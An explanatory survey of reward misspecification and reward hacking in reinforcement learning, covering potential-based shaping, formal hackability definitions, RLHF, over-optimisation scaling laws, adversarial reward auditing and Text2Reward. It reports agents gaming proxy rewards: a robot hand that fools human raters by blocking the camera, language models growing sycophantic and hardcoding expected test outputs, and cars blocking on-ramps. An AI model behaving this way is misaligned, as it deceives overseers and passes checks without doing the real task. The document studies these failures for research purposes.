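# Agents That Learn Their Own Reward Functions, and the Risk of Reward Misspecification

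## Reward functions and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule that computes it from what the agent does. This rule is easy to write for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss nothing, but harder for most other tasks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images usually needs a learned reward. For tasks that involve people, users may be unable to say what the rule should be. Researchers have therefore built systems that learn the reward function as well as the behaviour. Some train a neural network on people's judgements, while others have a language model write the reward function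 as a program, run it and revise it based on the results. A learned reward function can be wrong just as a handwritten one can, and it is not obvious whether learning removes such errors, adds new ones or only moves them to another part of the system.

### A small task

A toy cart starts on square 0 of a row of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, and has to reach square 4. The state is the agent's current situation, here the number of the square the cart is on. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here moving left or right, though moving left from square 0 leaves the cart in place. A policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, fixing one action for each state ("always go right"), or stochastic, fixing only the probability of each action ("toss a coin"). A rollout is one recorded run of a policy in its environment.

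The return is the sum of the rewards in a rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward on the first move counts in full, one on the second move is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, one on the third by γ², and so on. If the cart gets a reward of 1 for arriving at square 4 and 0 for everything else, and γ = 0.9, then driving straight there takes four moves and gives a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. If the cart first moves one square forward and back, it arrives on the sixth move and the return is 0.9⁵, about 0.59. With γ = 1, both returns would be 1. The value of a policy, written J(π), is its average return over random outcomes, and training adjusts the policy to increase J(π).

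The rule for the cart is one line of code: return 1 if the square is 4, otherwise 0. A reward function written as a readable program is called reward code, and in newer systems a language model usually writes it. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict human judgements, and its output serves as the reward. Anyone who knows the programming language can read reward code to look for mistakes. But a reward model consists of many numerical weights, so the practical way to inspect it is to run it on examples and look at the scores.

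### Sparse rewards and shaping

The cart's reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only on success. A dense reward arrives at many steps along the way. Sparse rewards are simple to write but hard to learn from, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random and gets no information until it happens to succeed. A cart that picks each move by coin toss needs 20 moves on average to reach a goal four squares away, and 10,100 to reach one 100 squares away. Parr (2024) warns in *Shaping*, a set of course slides, that random behaviour may never achieve the goal in more complicated tasks.

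The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make the task easier to learn. An obvious choice for the cart is to add +1 for each move towards the goal and nothing for a move away from it. With γ = 1, a cart that goes one square right and one square left returns to where it began with a reward of +1, and a hundred such loops give it 100. Driving straight to the goal gives it 4 for the four moves and 1 for arriving, and then the run ends. The cart therefore gets the most reward by putting off arrival for as long as it can.

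This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper that explained the failure.

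The explanation and the repair come from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, add the shaping reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the cart, let Φ be minus the number of squares left to the goal, so Φ is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is +1 for a move right and −1 for a move left, so it sums to zero over any loop. The total shaping reward is therefore 4 for every route from start to goal.

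The cancellation is general. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along a rollout from s₀ to s_T, and each potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. What remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). When γ is below 1 and the run is long, the first term shrinks to nothing, as Gleave and colleagues note in their short version of the argument, and Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping of this form therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount from a given start. Their order stays as it was, and the best policy is still the best. Without discounting, the proof needs two extra conditions, which Klassen lists: the potential of the end state must be zero, and every policy must reach that state sooner or later. (A cart that occasionally slips in the wrong direction would meet the second.)

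Ng and colleagues also show that the potential-based form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment, because any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. Most shaping in practice is not potential-based, and it is often harmless, but nothing guarantees that.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the speed of learning. Ng and colleagues report substantially shorter learning times with well-chosen potentials. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, found only marginal gains in speed on a simulated walking humanoid, although the potential-based terms were less sensitive to scaling. And under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ordering of policies even if that ordering is wrong.

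### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The intended objective is what the people concerned want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward that training uses in its place. Misspecification is a mismatch in how the two rank behaviours. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way. The definition is based on ranking because the size of the rewards matters much less. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change how policies compare. *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, points out that two reward functions can be numerically close but order policies in opposite ways, or far apart but order them identically.

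Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the intended objective, as in the example of the circling bicycle. Sometimes the environment is more at fault than the reward, as when a simulated agent skips the challenge by exploiting a glitch in the physics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward faults from environment faults because the first require changing what earns reward, while the second require fixing the bug or adding the missing constraint, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. A misspecified reward can also go unhacked for years if training never leads the agent to the behaviours that the proxy ranks wrongly.

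### What it means for a reward to be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values they assign to a policy π. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

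In words, at least one change of policy is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of rewards is unhackable as long as a policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean. Some policies with different true rewards tie on the proxy, but no ranking is reversed. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 2).

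The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can use randomized policies. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has a value of 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a value of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first policy is therefore better under the proxy, but the second is better under the true reward.

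Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. On the set of all stochastic policies, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract omits the case of identical rankings and says that one of the two must be constant.) A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each reward function therefore makes value a linear function of those frequencies, and the stochastic policies fill a region of the space of frequencies without gaps. Unless the two values increase in exactly the same direction in that space, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

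Considering only policies that are close to the best under the proxy does not help, since they too fill a region of policy space. But with a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a small condition that this theorem needed to exclude a degenerate case.

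A reward learned from limited evidence will almost always rank at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They advise using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deploying it.

But the theorem does not imply that training will find the reversed pair, or that the loss would be large if it did. Both policies may be useless, and no competent learner would settle on them. The reversal may also be no cause for concern. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change, which would score badly on dishes and very well on what people want, but it will not find that policy by chance. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

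Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the definition is clearly too restrictive and offer another. They start from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

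One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the autonomous cars were trained on speed alone, they learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. When the researchers kept the same proxy but added a penalty for straying from the states and actions of the base policy, the true reward rose to about −1,150. So a proxy can be hackable and still useful, provided something limits how far training optimizes it. This definition seems better for judging an experiment because it applies to the policy that training produced rather than to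 every possible policy, although the result depends on the choice of base policy.

### Three faults that look alike

If the cart still does not reach square 4 after training, the reward may rank behaviours wrongly, for example by giving more reward for looping than for arriving. This is misspecification, and more training will not fix it. The reward may instead rank behaviours correctly but be too hard to learn from, as with a sparse reward on a very long row. Or the reward may be good but the optimisation poor, for example because someone stopped the training too early or chose bad settings for the learning algorithm.

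Learned rewards are commonly tested by training an agent on them and watching the rollouts, but this conflates the quality of the reward with the performance of the agent. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward looks bad if the algorithm fails to optimise it, and that a bad reward can look good if its errors don't affect the agent's behaviour in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If the environment then changes so that A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

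A partial check on the reward function is to compute the proxy reward for behaviour that people know to be good. If the trained agent scores higher than the good behaviour while doing worse at the task, the reward ranks the two incorrectly. If the good behaviour scores higher, the reward ranks at least that pair correctly, and the problem is in the learning. The training record can then help explain the failure, because even an excellent algorithm has nothing to learn from if no rollout ever earned any reward. For many tasks, nobody has a known good behaviour to use in this check.

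Fixing one fault can also make another worse, because the reward that states the objective most faithfully may not be the best one to train on. Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent has limited abilities, its designer may get better results by giving it a goal different from the designer's own. Choosing the reward then becomes an optimisation problem itself.

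### Where a learned reward comes from

A system that learns its reward needs evidence about which rewards are good, and it can get this from three sources. One is training results. The system trains a policy on a candidate reward, measures the policy's success at the task with a fitness score, and revises the reward accordingly. The fitness score is separate from the reward, and could be the share of rollouts in which the cart arrives. Somebody has to supply this score, and an error in it will affect which reward the system chooses.

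Rewards can also come from human judgement. People compare two rollouts, comment on a video or press a button to show approval, and the system fits or rewrites the reward to match. But people can judge only what they notice, and Wang and colleagues describe how training can then favour surface features that tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone.

The last source is the agent itself, or a model much like it, judging whether a run succeeded. This is cheap and works at a scale that human raters cannot match. Wang and colleagues argue that it shifts the gap between proxy and objective without closing it, because the reward inherits the judging model's blind spots. When the agent and judge are the same model, it may well miss the same mistakes when grading that it missed while working.

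## Reward models trained on human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks such as a backflip, which most people can judge but few could write a formula to score. A person watches two short clips of an agent and says which is better, and a reward model learns from these choices. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human ratings and rankings, but on much simpler problems. Developers later made the method a standard part of training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer systems use people's choices to revise reward code instead of training a reward model, and some chatbots learn from their own users' ratings.

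### From choices to rewards

The method trains a policy and a reward model at the same time. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model currently predicts. Meanwhile, the system cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the rollouts and sends each pair to a person as a preference query. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or says that the two are impossible to compare. The system discards pairs that the person cannot compare. The reward model trains on the answers as they arrive. Because the clips come from the current policy, the person sees new kinds of behaviour soon after the agent learns them.

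A choice between two clips is not yet a reward. To connect them, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

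Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total reward R₁ of 2 and clip 2 a total reward R₂ of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. In the second case, training adjusts the network's weights to lower R₁ and raise R₂. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo scores predicts how often one beats the other.

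The plain formula doesn't account for careless answers. If two clips differ by 10 points, it predicts that a person will choose the worse one about once in 22,000 queries, but people are far less attentive than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

They also trained an ensemble of reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the same answers, and averaged the outputs. The system sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This was a crude way to choose queries, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

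### Tasks and results

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Contractors made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds on average for each.

The researchers also ran the method with a simulated rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its answers, the robotics agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, which is known as shaping.

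The results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers did not get past the first level. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with answers from the simulated rater. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

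The method was meant for tasks without a reward function. The main example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant". This is an anecdote, since the team gave the feedback and judged the elegance itself, but it fits the idea that some goals are easier to recognise than to write down.

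### What the person cannot see

The standard rewards for the robotics tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

In a more serious case from the blog post, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it through a single camera. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

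The reward model may have accurately predicted which clip people would choose. But because of the camera angle, people's choices didn't match what they wanted, which had the same effect as writing a wrong reward function. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have reinforced the error.

### When the comparisons stop

Another failure appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. As the policy changed, the agent reached situations that those clips did not cover, and people provided no new comparisons for them.

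Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They combined comparisons with recordings of expert play on nine games, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the reward model was already trained, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent that had learned alongside the reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply as the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the frozen model overrated.

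The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training. An exploit that becomes common in the agent's behaviour also appears in the clips, so the annotator can mark it as bad and the reward model can learn from the correction. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training, especially when the comparisons contained errors.

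In most of these experiments, however, the annotator was a program with access to the true reward, so a camera angle could not fool it. Human answers did clearly worse than the program's in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised dying, which the game score does not. Annotators also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour, much like the circling bicycle.

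### Over-optimisation

These experiments showed that a reward model can fail when an agent is trained against it, but not how quickly. Measuring the speed would take a very large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and served as proxy rewards. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

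Gao and colleagues optimised using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. They call this over-optimisation.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new policy had moved from the original, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new policy than under the original. It is 0 when the policies are identical. If the new policy writes only answers from a set that made up 1 per cent of the original policy's output, and keeps their relative frequencies, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n,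 which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score fits the formulas

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α is the gold reward gained per unit of distance, and β controls how fast that gain wears off. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, as an invented example. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and by d = 5 the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers had proposed this formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. (The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

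Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model as the policy did not make over-optimisation noticeably worse, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, picking the highest-scoring answers would partly select for answers whose noise happened to be high. The gold score would then rise less than the proxy score, but under simple assumptions about the noise it would never fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs mainly because the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length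 beyond the point where it helps.

A common safeguard is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from that point. It made the policy settle sooner, much as if training had been stopped early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. By contrast, in a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a penalty on unfamiliar states and actions turned a disastrous result into an improvement. Stopping early is still useful if one can tell when the gold score peaks, but in practice there is no gold score to check.

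The formula from Gao and colleagues can also be used to estimate the value of fresh comparisons. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single round, or about 1.4βd higher with four rounds. This calculation, which they did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

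Later work extended these curves to methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning formula fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

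Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. In a simplified model where the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, a larger K therefore adds risk without adding gain, and the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data. That is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 per cent.

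Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold scores much better than M or √M, although for the smallest proxy it was hardly distinguishable from log M. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

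### Accurate predictions and poor policies

Researchers can test a reward model on comparisons held out from training, but a low error there does not guarantee a good policy. The error is an average over the clips in the dataset, and the policy may behave in ways that are rare or absent in those clips.

Suppose one comparison in 1,000 involves a certain trick, and the reward model gets those comparisons wrong and all others right. Its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. But a policy trained on it may find the trick and use it in every rollout, and the reward model would then be wrong about everything the agent does. The same could happen with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent if the trick appeared in one comparison in 10,000.

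A guarantee requires a bound on the error in every policy's predicted value. If each prediction is within ε of the true value, the policy that looks best can be overrated by at most ε and the best policy underrated by at most ε, so choosing the wrong one loses at most 2ε. A test set cannot provide such a bound for behaviour that it rarely or never contains. Aouad and colleagues cite a related theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), which shows that a policy trained on a plainly fitted reward can fail even when the fit converges. A pessimistic fit, which lowers the estimated reward of behaviour with little data, can succeed if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

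Tien and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 distinct comparisons. The models predicted unseen comparisons about as well as those they had trained on, but policies trained with these models scored far lower on the true reward than policies trained on it directly.

The learned reward consistently scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so poor optimisation was not the cause, and better training would have made things worse. The reward model could also observe every feature on which the preferences depended, so missing information was not to blame, unlike in the case of the robot hand. The model had learned enough to pass the test, and in a task that involved scratching an itch it even correctly rated flailing below scratching, but it had not learned enough to be used for training.

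Causal confusion means relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can confuse running right with getting the coin, because nothing in the training levels distinguishes the two. A reward model can make the same mistake about what people prefer, and it will score well on any test set in which the coincidence still holds.

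### Catching the reward model's errors

Averaging an ensemble of reward models helps when their errors differ. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn to reward the same incidental features, and averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposed training a separate network to detect when a policy exploits the reward model.

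A language model, the hacker, first trains to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A second network, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The hacker also earns reward for getting past the auditor, so both improve together. Then a new policy trains on the original reward multiplied by the auditor's estimate raised to a power γ. With γ = 2, an answer estimated at 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, while one estimated at 0.21 keeps about 4 per cent.

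The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means exploiting visible tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
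| Reward model, no safeguard | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| With ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| With auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced hacking, but they also reduced helpfulness considerably. The auditor reduced hacking further and kept almost all the helpfulness. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers, which suggests that the benefit comes from more than the extra data. The rate of code gaming was still almost five times as high as before reinforcement learning. The auditor is itself a learned model that can be wrong, and it needs access to a frozen reward model's internals. Beigi and colleagues also note that it may miss failures caused by faults in the human preferences.

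Another approach is to trust the reward less where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of the reward when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or annotators give inconsistent ratings. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward hacking incidents on small grid-world tasks, though the annotators were simulated. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest. That is plausible for unfamiliar behaviour, but several people watching the robot hand through the same camera would probably all have wrongly agreed that it was holding the object.

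## Text2Reward: reward code revised after a person's comments

When a person compares two clips, the reward model learns which one they preferred but not why, whereas a written comment can give the reason. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots. A person then watched a video of the trained robot and commented on it in plain language, and GPT-4 rewrote the code. One comment can replace many comparisons. But the person never sees the code, so a fault in it gets corrected only if it shows in the robot's behaviour.

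### The predecessor: Language to Rewards

A few months earlier, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 build rewards from terms that engineers had already written. Each term measures the distance from a target, such as the difference between the height h of the robot's body and a desired height ψ. The reward is minus the weighted sum of these distances, so a height term with weight w contributes −w|h − ψ|. One call to GPT-4 turns the user's request into a detailed description of the movement, and a second call chooses the weights and targets.

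Their system, L2R, uses model predictive control instead of training a policy. It simulates possible actions a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the best plan and then plans again. Users therefore see the effect of a correction almost at once. On 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand, L2R reliably solved 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a system in which the language model could only combine ready-made skills.

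A fixed list of terms limits what the reward can express. Text2Reward lets GPT-4 write any Python function, including if-else statements that change the reward from one stage of a task to the next. To test whether the stages matter, Xie and colleagues removed the if-else statements from the expert reward code for six tasks, leaving a plain sum as in L2R. Policies trained on these sums did about as well as those trained on GPT-4's code in three simple tasks but failed in three harder ones. This test used reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about how well plain sums work with the planning method that L2R was built for.

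### How the loop works

The user starts with an instruction, such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." The prompt also describes the environment as a set of Python classes. The classes list the robot, the objects, and what the code can read from them, such as positions, speeds and whether the gripper is holding an object. An expert on the simulator writes this description, which works for many tasks.

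The prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects, including the distance from gripper to object and a penalty on large movements, and recommends splitting the reward into stages with if-else statements. It describes helper functions, such as those for calculating rotations. The prompt therefore supplies a good deal of expert knowledge about rewards, although Xie and colleagues call their method "data-free".

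The few-shot version, unlike the zero-shot version, adds an example to GPT-4's prompt. The system searches a library of instructions with verified reward code and retrieves the instruction most similar to the new one, along with its code. It excludes the expert code for the task at hand.

The system then runs the code. If it crashes, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4 for another attempt. This reduced the error rate from about 10 per cent to near zero. In a separate check without such repairs, 13 of 100 zero-shot programs and 10 of 100 few-shot programs contained errors, mostly because GPT-4 had misused the environment's classes or invented attributes for them. Running the code finds only this kind of mistake, so a program that runs smoothly but rewards the wrong behaviour still passes.

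Next, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the reward. Training took between half an hour and ten hours per task. The user watches a video of the policy and writes down what the robot did and what should change. GPT-4 receives its old code and these comments, with instructions to identify missing or wrong steps. It then writes new reward code, and a new policy is trained on it.

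### A generated reward, term by term

The few-shot code for lifting a cube by 20 centimetres first checks for success. If the cube is high enough and the arm's joints are almost still, the reward for that step is 5 and the function ends. Otherwise it adds up three terms:

- a reaching reward of 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so this term approaches 1 as the gripper gets closer
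- a reward of 1 if the gripper has grasped the cube
- a lifting reward of 1 − tanh(5e), where e is the distance in metres from the cube to the target height. It counts only while the gripper holds the cube.

The expert code that comes with the simulator has the same structure but different weights. The table gives the reward per step under both, assuming d is 0 once the gripper has reached the cube.

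| Situation | Generated code | Expert code |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gripper at the cube, no grasp | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Holding the cube on the table | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| Holding it at 10 cm | 2.54 | 1.75 |
| Holding it at 20 cm, arm moving | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Holding it at 20 cm, arm still | 5.00 | 2.25 |

Both rewards rise as the task progresses, but the expert code barely rewards the arm for stopping at the end, which success requires. The generated code adds 2 points for stopping. Its weights and some of its variable names match the expert code for a different task, Pick Cube, so that was very probably the retrieved example. The few-shot results therefore depend partly on human experts' solutions to closely related problems.

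This reward is not potential-based, because the robot earns it at every step and not just for making progress. Whether it works depends on what happens after success, which is set outside the code. If the run continues, a robot that holds the cube still at the right height keeps earning 5 per step. If success ended the run, the robot would earn 5 only once, while hovering just below the target would earn almost 3 per step, worth up to 60 with a discount factor of 0.95. The robot would then do best never to finish, like the cart that put off its arrival.

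### Results without feedback

Xie and colleagues tested 17 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, ten from the MetaWorld benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2. Both benchmarks come with expert reward code and a separate check for success. On 13 of the 17 tasks, policies trained on generated code learned about as fast and succeeded about as often as policies trained on the expert code, or did better. The researchers tuned the training settings for the expert code and used the same settings for the generated code, which if anything favoured the expert code.

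The six locomotion tasks had no expert reward and no success check. Two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant, learned movements such as flips, lying down and waving a leg. Success rates were between 94 and 100 per cent over 100 rollouts per task, but the researchers judged success themselves by watching the videos and agreeing on a verdict.

GPT-4 wrote a reward for the Hopper's back flip without any human comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 to teach a similar robot the trick. All 100 rollouts passed, but the printed code rewards rotation at the foot joint in either direction and penalises moving backwards, so it doesn't distinguish a back flip from a front flip. If the videos do show back flips, the direction came from the robot's build or from chance, not from the reward.

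Policies trained in simulation to pick up and stack cubes also worked on a real Franka Panda arm. A depth camera and image-segmentation software estimated where the cubes were. Xie and colleagues demonstrate this with videos but report no success rate.

### Feedback on stacking and lying down

The researchers tried repeated feedback on Stack Cube, where the robot has to place cube A on cube B and let go. They wrote the comments themselves, after seeing the video and the learning curve but not the code.

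In the first few-shot attempt, the robot put cube A in place but kept hold of it. The person commented that it should release the cube after stacking it. The instruction had already said this, and the first reward function had included it. Under that function, holding the cube in position earned about 3 per step, and a stable stack with the gripper off earned 5. The function therefore ranked these two outcomes correctly under the check on known good behaviour, again provided that runs continue after success. The robot probably had trouble learning to let go. If it nudges the cube during release, it loses the rewards for grasping and placing, and its reward per step falls from about 3 to 1 or less until the cube is back in position.

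After the comment, GPT-4 raised the reward for a released stack to 10, while a stack still in the gripper earned 5. The robot then succeeded some of the time. In a second comment, the person asked for a "denser reward to complete the task more stably". GPT-4 added more intermediate terms, and the robot's success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

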